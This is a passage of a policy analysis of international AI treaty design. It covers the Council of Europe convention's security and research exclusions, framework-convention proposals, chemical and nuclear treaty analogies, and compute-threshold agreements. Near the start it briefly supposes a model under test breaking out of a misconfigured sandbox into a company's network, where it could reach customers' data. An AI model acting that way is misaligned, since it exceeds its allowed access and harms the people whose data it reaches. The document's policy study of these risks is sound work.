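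The research exclusion would not protect a developer whose model was already available for use. For an unreleased model, whether the exclusion applies depends on how the words "undertaken in such a way that they have the potential to interfere" are read. If they refer to the test as planned, the treaty does not cover it, because a sealed simulation has no such potential. If they refer to the test as it actually ran, the treaty covers it, because the connection was open and a model that breaks into a company's network may reach customers' personal data.

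The second reading is better because the clause refers to how people carry out a test, not what they intended. But under this reading, the developer learns that the treaty applied only when they discover the misconfiguration. By then, it is too late to assess the risk before the test. A clearer rule would cover any test of a model with dangerous capabilities and require the developer to check the isolation before starting, but it would need a definition of dangerous capabilities.

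A break-in also does not always interfere with human rights. If a model entered a firm's server and accessed only technical files, the firm would have grounds for a criminal complaint, but the convention probably would not apply.

Even on the wider reading, Article 3(1)(b) would leave the response to the government of the country concerned. The convention could not have helped in these cases, because Anthropic, Meta and Google are American and the United States has not ratified it. For parties, Article 25(2) would probably be the most useful provision, because it says governments should share what they know about such incidents. But the article does not require companies to tell their governments anything.

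### Military use in the ozone and climate treaties

Treaty negotiators can choose to cover the armed forces. The Montreal Protocol has no military exclusion, and its limits on production and imports apply whoever the final customer is. This mattered because air forces and navies relied on halons to put out fires in aircraft and ships.

A government that needs a substance after its phase-out date can ask the other parties for an essential-use exemption. The criteria, which the parties adopted in 1992, require that the use be necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, that there be no feasible alternative, and that existing stocks be insufficient. In 1993 the parties decided that industrialised countries needed no new halon production for 1994, partly because enough recycled halon was available. The protocol doesn't regulate use, so armed forces could keep using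 the halon they had, and the US military built up a reserve. The parties did let the United States continue using the solvent methyl chloroform to make rocket motors for the space shuttle and for Titan launchers, which carried military satellites.

The climate treaties are more lenient towards armed forces. A decision at the Kyoto conference in 1997 kept emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter out of national totals, though governments were supposed to report them separately. The totals also excluded fuel for international flights and shipping, including military fuel, but they included domestic military activity such as tank exercises. The Paris Agreement has no military exclusion, but reporting is patchy, and governments can merge military figures with others to keep them confidential. Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory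 estimated in 2022 that armed forces produce about 5.5 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

The ozone treaty's approach would be harder to apply to military AI. A government can request 50 tonnes of solvent without revealing much about its rockets, but a request to exempt a model might disclose what the model can do. The climate approach is a more realistic minimum, though the AI convention doesn't require it. A government could report how many systems it had excluded for national security and confirm that a national body had reviewed them, without describing them.

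### Could a protocol restore what the convention excludes?

A protocol could legally cover security, defence or research if it had its own scope clause, because states can agree in a new treaty to more than they accepted in an old one. The provisions of some Council of Europe protocols, such as the 1998 protocol on human cloning, are treated as additional articles of the parent convention. Article 3 would apply to a frontier-AI protocol drafted that way, so a government could avoid the protocol by calling a model a security project, even if frontier AI were precisely defined.

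The Council of Europe has already tried to reverse an exclusion of this kind. Its 1981 data protection convention let governments declare that they would not apply it to certain categories of files, and some used this to exclude state security files. The 2018 protocol modernising the convention removed that option but still allowed limited exceptions for national security and defence. Its substance is a good model for an AI protocol, though its slow ratification suggests that an AI protocol could also be slow to take effect.

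The agreement required depends on the route and the subject. Any party could block an amendment to Article 3 by not accepting it. The Committee of Ministers might be able to adopt a separate protocol with two thirds of the votes cast, provided those votes also came from a majority of its members.

The research exclusion would be the easiest to reverse. No constitutional rule prevents this, although the EU would have to go beyond the AI Act, which also exempts most research done before a product reaches the market. As with any frontier treaty, getting the countries where the leading developers work to join would be harder.

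A protocol on **national security** would need the consent of governments that are not yet parties to the convention. The EU joined without its member states, but it has no power to accept duties for their intelligence services. Those states would have to join the protocol themselves, and probably the convention first. They would also have to accept rules on a subject they told the Commission to exclude.

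Defence raises an additional problem because the Council of Europe's Statute also excludes it. To remove that exclusion, the Committee of Ministers would have to recommend the change with no votes against, and two thirds of the Council's 46 members would then have to ratify it. Ævarsdóttir's argument suggests that a protocol limited to the human rights effects of military AI might not need a change to the Statute, because the European Convention on Human Rights already applies to some military activities. Governments that opposed such a protocol could still cite the Statute as a reason to send the subject back to Geneva, where the talks on autonomous weapons have yet to produce a protocol.

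## Proposals for a global framework convention on AI, tested against the record

The Council of Europe's convention has no separate rules for frontier models, and China can join it only if every party agrees. In 2024 two groups of researchers each proposed a global framework convention instead. The proposals differ mainly in how much governments would settle when they sign.

### Nine protocols and four levels of risk

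*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for a Canadian think tank, proposes a short convention with one broad aim, "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity. The convention would state some principles, such as preparing for the worst case, and set up a Conference of the Parties. To get quick agreement, it would leave most other institutions to the protocols.

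The proposal lists nine possible subjects for protocols. Three concern benefits: access to safe AI, public goods such as vaccines, and a fair distribution of the income that AI generates. Four concern dangers: threats to public safety, concentrated power, manipulation of people's beliefs, and military use. The last two concern how humanity should make decisions about advanced AI, including AI that might be sentient. These are only examples, and governments would not have to negotiate any of them.

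Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with public safety because the harm could be enormous and might come within a few years, and because rival governments share an interest in preventing it. Their safety protocol sorts AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Negligible | No common restrictions |
| 2 | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
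| 3 | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may build and run the system |
| 4 | Unacceptable | Nobody may build the system until adequate safeguards exist |

The convention would leave the definition of frontier AI to the protocol, and the protocol would defer it again by naming the tiers without fixing the boundaries between them. A scientific commission would estimate the risk of each type of model, and a council would set the limits.

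Deferring the definition to a council is probably the safer of the two steps. If the protocol gave it enough power, the council could move a boundary without ratification, much as the ozone parties adjust their limits. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't say how the council would vote, and under a consensus rule it might never set the first limit.

The council would also need a way to measure risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor core must typically be below one in 10,000 a year. They want regulators to consider a reasonable range of estimates when scientists disagree about a model, and to be guided by the most cautious.

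Suppose the council borrowed the nuclear figure of one in 10,000 as the upper limit for tier 2, and estimates of a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe ranged from one in a million to one in 5,000. Only the joint laboratory could run the model, because the highest estimate is twice the limit, even though the lowest is a hundredth of it. Governments would then argue about which estimates were reasonable.

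Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have much less to work from. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that researchers consider model testing an immature science and that Britain's AI institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The review also cites the researcher Righetti's point that a model unable to answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

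Governments may find the third tier harder to accept than any definition of frontier AI, because they would have to forbid their own companies from building their most advanced products. A government signing the convention could not know whether the protocol would require such a ban, so it would have a reason to keep the protocol weak.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues set no dates but want governments to adopt both texts as soon as possible. They suggest that a core group could adopt the safety protocol first, though it should eventually apply everywhere.

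### Firm duties from the start

Villalobos and Maas would settle more in the convention itself. Their hybrid convention ranges from safety standards and joint research to emergency response, and imposes specific duties wherever states already agree.

Villalobos and Maas's evidence of agreement includes two UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, in which governments supported AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" and consistent with human rights. They also see a growing view among governments and experts that some kinds of AI should be illegal. They conclude that the convention could contain outright prohibitions, such as a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan over longer periods, that may be misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend), or that people could easily misuse on a wide scale.

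That conclusion goes well beyond the resolutions, which are not binding and use adjectives that fit almost any policy. Negotiators would also have to agree, before anyone signed, on how far ahead a system must plan to fall under the ban. AI agents now on sale can plan and carry out hours of work, so a literal reading might ban existing products, even though longer-range planning may have sounded like a future capability in 2024.

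To limit later delay, Villalobos and Maas would oblige the parties to negotiate a list of protocols, perhaps within set periods. The parties could add subjects as new problems appeared. As with the biotechnology treaties, a list would probably help keep a frontier-AI protocol on the agenda without ensuring that it was completed on time.

| Question | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Villalobos and Maas |
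| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the convention itself contain? | Aims, principles and a Conference of the Parties | Those, plus specific duties and bans where states agree |
| When do states define the most dangerous systems? | After the safety protocol, through its council | At signature for banned systems, in protocols for others |
| Must states negotiate protocols? | No, the nine subjects are suggestions | Yes, from a list that may carry deadlines |
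| When does verification begin? | Under the safety protocol | At once, if governments will accept it |
| Why would a reluctant state join? | Left for further research | Access to markets and to the benefits of AI |

### Incentives and enforcement

Under Villalobos and Maas's proposal, members could open their markets only to countries that follow international standards for managing risk. They could also share some benefits of AI only with countries that comply, as the nuclear non-proliferation regime offers peaceful technology to states that accept its limits.

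The ozone treaty used trade in a similar way, since producers outside it risked losing customers. But the leading AI developers are mostly American and Chinese, so a small country that shut out an uncertified model would lose access to it, while the developer would lose very little. The threat of exclusion is more credible from a large market such as the EU.

Villalobos and Maas write that researchers have "empirically demonstrated" that economic incentives make treaties more effective. Their source is a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that over ten years his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies.

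*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, written by Poirier and Hoffman for policymakers, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Of the design choices examined as ways to improve treaties on the environment, human rights and other subjects, only enforcement mechanisms showed promise.

The study supports a narrower claim than the one Villalobos and Maas make, because punishing members that break the rules is different from rewarding countries for joining. Governments may accept enforcement mostly in treaties they already mean to obey, in which case adding it to an AI treaty would have less effect than the results suggest.

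Hoffman's team did not compare framework conventions with self-contained treaties, so their results cannot show that deferral fails. The results do count against postponing enforcement, which most framework conventions do. But the team also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments regarded as normal, rather than through slow legal processes, and regular meetings of the parties could plausibly help with that.

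### What governments have called for since

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 are generally less detailed on treaty design. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, recommends a UN platform on AI safety. The General Assembly would authorise the platform, and governments would gradually accept binding duties through conventions. The report gives the climate convention as an example. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the Chinese developer MiniMax, but their contributions don't commit the companies to anything.

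This plan sets up the institution before any treaty exists. Governments would later consult on how to classify risk, using the international scale for nuclear accidents as a template. That scale is an awkward guide for frontier AI because officials use it to rate events that have already happened, while a frontier treaty would need to classify a model before it caused any harm.

Other researchers doubt that governments can conclude any AI treaty soon. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to rely instead on the existing mix of institutions, voluntary codes and technical standards, which might help prepare for a later treaty.

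Diplomacy in late 2026 looks closer to that last approach. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

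The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Such a framework need not be a framework convention, or a treaty at all.

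If governments did want a treaty by November 2027, the deadline itself would push them to defer defining frontier AI. The landmine ban took fourteen months from invitation to signature, even though its negotiators could outvote objectors. A year might be enough to negotiate a convention that sets aims and creates institutions, but it would leave little time to agree on which models those institutions should oversee.

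### Does a broad start lead to firm rules?

The usual case for deferral begins with the claim that more governments will join a treaty if it starts with general duties, which are easier to accept, and leaves firm rules for later. Villalobos and Maas add an argument from the legal scholar Timothy Meyer. Powerful states can normally choose their negotiating partners issue by issue, but a treaty with a standing conference gives every member a place in later talks. That is valuable to the many countries with no frontier developers, which might otherwise learn the rules only after the United States and China had settled them.

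However, a government can treat a general duty as the most it has to do. For example, Villalobos and Maas note that under the tobacco convention, measures to reduce demand for tobacco "may include" taxes and limits on duty-free sales. A government can cite this clause to justify a heavy tax, or point to the word "may" to avoid one. A convention that asked for "appropriate" tests of advanced AI would leave governments the same choice.

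Reluctant states can also join the parent treaty and refuse its protocols, as the United States did with Kyoto and Canada did with the biosafety protocol. Wide membership makes up for such refusals only if most countries contribute to the problem, but few countries develop frontier models.

In *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000), George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom examined the theory behind starting a regime with nearly universal membership and few demands. Governments that follow this model expect regular meetings and shared science to make members want to do more. They compared the model with the record of environmental regimes and found little evidence that such a start produced deeper cooperation, by which they meant agreements that make states do much more than they would have done anyway. Downs had earlier drawn on environmental regimes in *Enforcement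 and the Evolution of Cooperation* to answer scholars who doubted the value of enforcement.

European integration, which Gilligan (2004) discusses, illustrates the reasoning. Six countries signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957. If less enthusiastic neighbours had taken part, they would have refused such close integration, and the six would have had to settle for less. Downs and other co-authors inferred that large treaties become deeper if they start with few members and admit more later. The ozone regime partly fits this pattern, because the Montreal Protocol could take effect with only a few members.

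Gilligan argues that breadth and depth conflict only if every member has to adopt the same policy. If duties can differ, a reluctant country can join on easier terms without weakening anyone else's duties. An AI treaty could vary duties in this way, for example by asking more of countries that host large data centres. Varying the scope definition would be much harder, because if China and the United States each had their own definition of frontier AI, neither could tell whether the other was complying.

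The study by Downs, Danish and Barsoom is the comparative study most relevant to framework conventions, since many such conventions start broad and shallow. But it covers environmental treaties up to 2000, and governments do not choose treaty designs at random. They may well use broad, vague agreements for their hardest disputes, in which case these agreements would have a poor record even if the design did no harm.

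Matz-Lück uses this point to object to the whole method. As Villalobos and Maas summarise her argument, governments resort to a framework convention because they are in a political stalemate. Signing it doesn't end the stalemate, so the talks on any protocol with specific, enforceable duties will be long and difficult too.

The dates mostly support her. Villalobos and Maas count eleven years between the entry into force of the climate convention and that of the Kyoto Protocol, and ten for the biodiversity convention and its biosafety protocol. The exception is ozone, where the gap was about four months. It shows that a stalemate can end quickly, though mostly for reasons outside the convention.

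Her argument is weaker where governments disagree because they lack information. A government that doubts whether a capability is dangerous may accept a rule once the evidence is clear, so it makes sense to keep talking. But more evidence will not persuade a government that accepts the danger and wants to keep its lead. Both kinds of disagreement exist over frontier AI. The talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent, because governments accepted a working description of the weapons and still refused a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

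### When a convention hides a failure

A vague convention may also be worse than an open failure to agree. Radoslav Dimitrov argues in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) that governments sometimes deliberately create bodies with no real powers to conceal the collapse of negotiations or to give themselves an excuse for doing nothing more. His cases are the UN Forum on Forests, the UN Commission on Sustainable Development and the Copenhagen Accord on climate change.

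None of the three is a framework convention. Dimitrov chose them because they were empty, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Still, they make it less safe to assume that a weak institution will grow stronger. The UN created its forest forum after governments had failed to agree on a forest treaty, and a quarter of a century later there is still no treaty.

Villalobos and Maas warn that an ineffective AI convention could create the illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. They still think almost any agreement may be better than none, because the parties can fill the gaps later through their conference or through networks of national officials.

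Whether that happens depends a good deal on what the seemingly empty treaty requires in the meantime. The climate convention's emissions inventories, for example, gave later negotiators figures they needed. An AI convention that required reports on large training runs could be similarly useful before governments agreed on limits. Governments would need a rough definition of which runs to report, but they might accept that more easily than a definition that triggered a ban.

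### Learning before legislating

Villalobos and Maas also defend deferral because it lets negotiators base a protocol on better evidence instead of locking in rules early.

This is a good argument for delaying some rules but a weaker one for a convention, because governments can learn without one. The World Internet Conference group reports that the UN General Assembly has already provided for an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. The *International AI Safety Report*, which drew contributors from 33 countries, appeared in January 2025, according to Scholefield and colleagues. In climate policy, too, the scientific panel came before the treaty.

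A convention could, however, give scientists access to the results of companies' internal tests. A panel can read published research, but it cannot make a company hand over these results. Parties to a convention could agree to collect and share them, which would make the waiting period more productive.

Lawyers made a related argument in the 2000s when they proposed a framework convention on nanotechnology. They argued that an official process had to exist before something went wrong, because there would be no time to build one afterwards. Governments never negotiated the treaty, and no nanotechnology disaster has followed. The lack of a disaster is mildly reassuring about nanotechnology but is little evidence about AI. The case does show that such warnings have not been enough to start negotiations.

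### One regime or several

Villalobos and Maas expect AI law to split if there is no common framework. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety rules light enough to protect their lead. China might then bring together countries that felt excluded, under a treaty with more weight on sharing benefits. A framework convention could offer each side something it wants, with safety in one protocol and benefits in another.

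They cite the convention on conventional weapons as an example of a treaty that bridged political divisions. It did bring Cold War rivals into one agreement in 1980, but its later record on autonomous weapons suggests that it is easier to keep rivals negotiating than to get them to agree on a new rule.

Optional protocols can also recreate the split inside the convention. Under the nine protocols that Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest, each party could choose which to join, giving 512 (2⁹) possible sets of commitments. Most countries would probably settle into a few groups, which might look much like the rival blocs the framework was meant to prevent.

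Negotiators could reduce the problem by linking protocols, so that a country had to accept the safety rules before it could share in the benefits. This would work best on countries that expect to receive benefits. The United States and China would supply most of the benefits, so they could ignore the offer.

### What could change during the wait

All these arguments depend on negotiators having time to spare. Delay may be unusually harmful in the case of AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

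About two and a half years passed between the adoption of the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. If costs kept falling at Epoch AI's rate for that long, the total would be:

13 × 13 × √13 ≈ 13 × 13 × 3.6 ≈ 600

A job that cost $1 million in computing when governments signed the convention would cost about $1,600 when they adopted the protocol. The second figure depends heavily on how fast the cost falls, but even a much slower fall would matter.

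| Fall in cost each year | Fall over 2.5 years | Later price of a $1 million job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13-fold | About 600-fold | About $1,600 |
| 5-fold | About 56-fold | About $18,000 |
| 3-fold | About 16-fold | About $64,000 |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The trend may slow, and a benchmark score measures skill on a test, not the ability to do harm. Progress on single tests has also been uneven. Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, which is far faster than the average. The calculation should not be extended too far either, since it would give a fall of more than a millionfold over the five and a half years between the climate convention and Kyoto.

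The illustration still shows a difference from ozone. Mostly the same companies made CFCs in 1985 and 1987, so negotiators lost little by waiting. With AI, a capability that only a few companies and governments can afford at signature might be within reach of a small criminal group by the time a protocol is ready. A protocol covering only the leading models of its day would miss that capability. Ratification would add to the delay. The Montreal Protocol took another fifteen months to enter into force, which at Epoch AI's rate would mean a further fall of roughly 25-fold.

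Falling costs are also a problem for early definitions, because they would make a threshold written into the convention outdated. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who think regulators may need to revise limits on training compute as often as every couple of months. Treaty amendments and protocols take longer than that, so from the day the treaty took effect, the parties would need a body that could change the threshold by its own decision.

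## The alternative: agreements that define what they cover at signature

A treaty can settle its scope at signature and still let its members update part of it later. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons under a broad definition and gives inspectors lists of chemicals that members can update. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) never defines a nuclear weapon, yet it has lasted for more than half a century. The two treaties give a fair idea of which definitions an AI agreement would need from the start.

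### Chemical weapons: a purpose and a list

Article II of the convention, in the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, treats any toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Many ordinary products fit that description, so the definition depends mostly on purpose. Governments may hold toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research and medicine, for protection against chemical weapons, for military uses that don't rely on toxicity, and for law enforcement. The type and quantity of the chemicals must also fit the purpose.

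A waterworks can therefore keep tanks of chlorine, but an army that fills shells with chlorine has made a chemical weapon.

Inspectors can't visit every factory that handles something poisonous, so an annex to the convention lists, in three schedules, the chemicals that governments must declare and open to checks. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* confirms that any chemical meant for use as a weapon counts as one, listed or not, so the ban covers weapons that use chlorine, which is on none of the schedules.

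An attack in England showed how the convention's general definition and its lists work together. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that the lists stayed the same from April 1997 to June 2020, despite published claims that Soviet scientists had investigated a more toxic family of nerve agents, the novichoks. In March 2018 someone used one in Salisbury against Sergey Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Britain told OPCW's Executive Council that Russia had very probably either used the agent or lost control of it, which Russia denied. Britain could make this accusation under the convention at once because the general definition already covered the agent. The routine rules for listed chemicals did not apply to it until 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019).

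The convention also shows that governments can leave some terms unsettled without much harm. It has special rules for weapons made between 1925 and 1946 that have deteriorated too far to use, but according to the OPCW, the parties have not yet agreed how to judge whether a weapon is still usable. Governments have to destroy these weapons either way, so the lack of agreed criteria mainly affects the timetable.

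### Nuclear weapons: a date

Article I of the NPT forbids the nuclear powers to transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" to anyone (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The treaty doesn't define either term, but there are few doubtful cases, and "other nuclear explosive devices" covers the most obvious one, a bomb that a government says is for a peaceful purpose such as digging canals. In 1965 American and Soviet negotiators argued instead about what counted as spreading weapons, because the Soviet Union feared that NATO nuclear sharing would give West Germany access to them.

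Inspectors can also work without a definition of a weapon, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for uranium and plutonium. Its statute had defined those materials before anyone signed the NPT.

The treaty does define a nuclear-weapon state. According to a summary in the Greek newspaper To Vima, it is one that had detonated a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify. The treaty could not have worked without this definition, because it lets those five keep their weapons for now and requires all other countries to have none. Without a cutoff date, a country could have joined the privileged group by testing a bomb. The date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could rush to meet it.

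The drawback is that the cutoff date is fixed, so India, which tested a nuclear device in 1974, could join the treaty today only as a state without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that gave special rights to countries with frontier developers on a certain date would be just as clear, but it would have the same difficulty attracting countries that gained frontier developers later.

The NPT does not define nuclear weapons, which makes it a poor model for frontier AI. Governments recognise a nuclear explosion when they detect one, but two regulators can study the same AI model and disagree about whether it is dangerous. The Chemical Weapons Convention's test, which depends on what a chemical is intended for, would also work badly for AI because a developer can cause a disaster without intending harm. Drafters of AI treaties have mostly looked for something physical to count, as the IAEA does with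 nuclear material.

### Three AI proposals

Agreements that define what they cover at signature usually do so by training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, some of which specify a threshold.

The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 would cover public and private developers, and civilian and military models. Government AI safety institutes would test any model above a compute threshold during its development, and accredited auditors could check the company's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the governments would have to ensure that development paused. The proposal makes no exception for an international laboratory.

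A government signing this treaty would know how regulators would measure a model but not what threshold they would apply, because the institutes would set and revise it. Scholefield and colleagues don't explain how the institutes would settle a disagreement. They note that China had no official national institute, only five bodies that together did similar work. China would presumably have to choose one of them or let other countries' institutes set the threshold.

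*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines far more in its draft treaty, which has twenty definitions. The draft describes superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that capability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors need to prove only that a developer broke a numerical limit.

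The draft sets several limits. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to a monitored site. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, so sixteen of them at full speed would reach the approval limit in:

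10²² ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or about a week

The ban starts at a hundred times as many operations, so the owner of a legal, unmonitored group of chips would need about two years to reach it. The definition of a chip cluster thus makes the ban on training runs enforceable. But the draft leaves the exact meaning of "AI chip" to an annex.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap on training compute and asks how it should end. The cap would apply from the start, and a new organisation would spend up to five years working out when governments could safely relax it. A country could leave with four months' notice, a period based partly on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. That would give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

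| Question | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is covered? | Advanced general-purpose models | Training runs, chip clusters and some research | Training runs |
| How is the line drawn? | Compute, possibly with other measures | Fixed figures for compute and chips | A cap on compute |
| What is the duty? | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Approval above one limit, a ban above another | No training above the cap |
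| Who may move the line? | AI safety institutes | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |
| How long does it last? | Not specified | Indefinitely, with a review every three years | Five years, with a possible extension of two |

### The case for defining first

Inspectors can work out where to look and what evidence to collect once they know what to count. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: watching the chips in monitored sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 16 H100s, about 600 times lower.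 Inspectors would need sales records, informants and power data to find the smaller sites. Negotiators can discover this problem before signing only if they have a specific threshold to discuss.

Governments also want to know what they are giving up. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes about what vague words mean, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But that treaty entered into force only in 1990, partly because the two governments disagreed about how to verify the size of each other's explosions.

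A treaty therefore has to define the method of measurement as well as the limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues does so for compute. Developers would count the operations they performed or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever was higher, so they could not lower their total by changing the number format.

Opponents also can't use an open definition to delay the rules, as they could in the talks on autonomous weapons. Other governments learn of any opposition while they can still offer concessions or go ahead without the objector.

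### How an early line fails

Algorithms improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold fall a year. Suppose that a model needs 10²⁴ operations when governments sign. Five years later, developers could build an equally capable one with:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ = 10²⁴ ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10²¹ operations

That is below the 10²² at which the draft treaty begins to require approval. A model at the limit of the ban on the first day would need no approval a little over four years later, unless someone had lowered the thresholds. To slow this process, the draft bans research into better training methods. This is much more restrictive than a limit on compute and harder to verify.

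Developers can also build systems just below a threshold. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 strictly limited capital ships, which it defined as warships, other than aircraft carriers, above 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches. The naval powers soon built cruisers close to both figures. An AI company could stop training just short of a threshold and improve the model in ways that didn't count towards it. Scher and colleagues anticipate some of this by including fine-tuning in their definition of training and setting a separate limit for older models. They also warn that a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards methods the ban didn't cover.

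A broad prohibition in addition to the compute threshold would help, as it did with novichoks. For AI, it might require governments to ban any model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, whatever its training compute. Regulators would again have to judge capability, but only for models below the threshold.

The most familiar objection is that governments rarely manage to amend a multilateral treaty. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a third of the parties must support holding an amendment conference, where a majority of all parties must vote in favour and none against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. According to Scher and colleagues, states have never amended the NPT or the Outer Space Treaty, relying instead on conferences every five years for the NPT and new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty.

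The same article has a much easier procedure for changing the lists of chemicals. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after the parties receive notice. If a state objects, the full conference can decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. Parliaments don't have to ratify the change. Negotiators can therefore put an AI treaty's duties in the main text and its figures in an annex, as the Montreal Protocol does with its chemicals.

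But an easy procedure helps little if nobody starts it. The chemical lists went unchanged for 23 years, and it took an attempted assassination to get novichoks onto the agenda. Even then, the parties agreed only "after months of wrangling", according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

### Starting with a few states

A small group can agree on a definition and revise it faster than 190 governments can. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China would initially sit on the council that controls the treaty. An amendment would take effect for every member as soon as the council agreed to it. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

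Nuclear history offers some support for this approach. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear policy. One argument in that literature is that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers saw limiting the spread of weapons as in their own interest. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American plan for international control of nuclear technology, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance.

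But when either of two governments can veto a revision, the one that wants looser rules can get them by blocking every change, because an unchanged threshold allows more capable models every year as the technology improves. Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as a protection against pressure to relax the limits. It protects the threshold itself well enough, but not the level of safety the threshold was meant to secure.

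Other countries would also object, because a country like India or France might have to accept limits on its own companies that the United States and China could rewrite without its vote. Hatz reports the criticism that clubs of advanced states can deepen global inequality. The draft would also allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack facilities building superintelligence anywhere, including in countries outside the agreement. Since the definition could be used to justify an air strike, it has to be far more precise than one that only triggers an audit.

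Finke starts with a larger group, China and the members of NATO. That would give more governments a say, but if all 33 had to agree on when to relax the cap, any one of them could block the decision. Finke suggests the treaty could instead name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough.

### A definition with an end date

Negotiators could also write a rough definition that is binding immediately and set a date for it to expire or be reviewed. The Vienna Convention on ozone postponed setting limits. Finke would reverse that order for AI, setting limits first and deciding later when to lift them, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

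Under Finke's plan, if governments missed the date, the agreement would end unless the parties accepted the new conditions or agreed to extend it. A government that wanted to free its companies from the cap could reject every proposal for five years and then let the cap expire. Finke also points out that developers who expected a fixed term to end could spend its last months preparing to expand.

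Some earlier arms treaties with fixed terms were made permanent, while others expired. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has expired.

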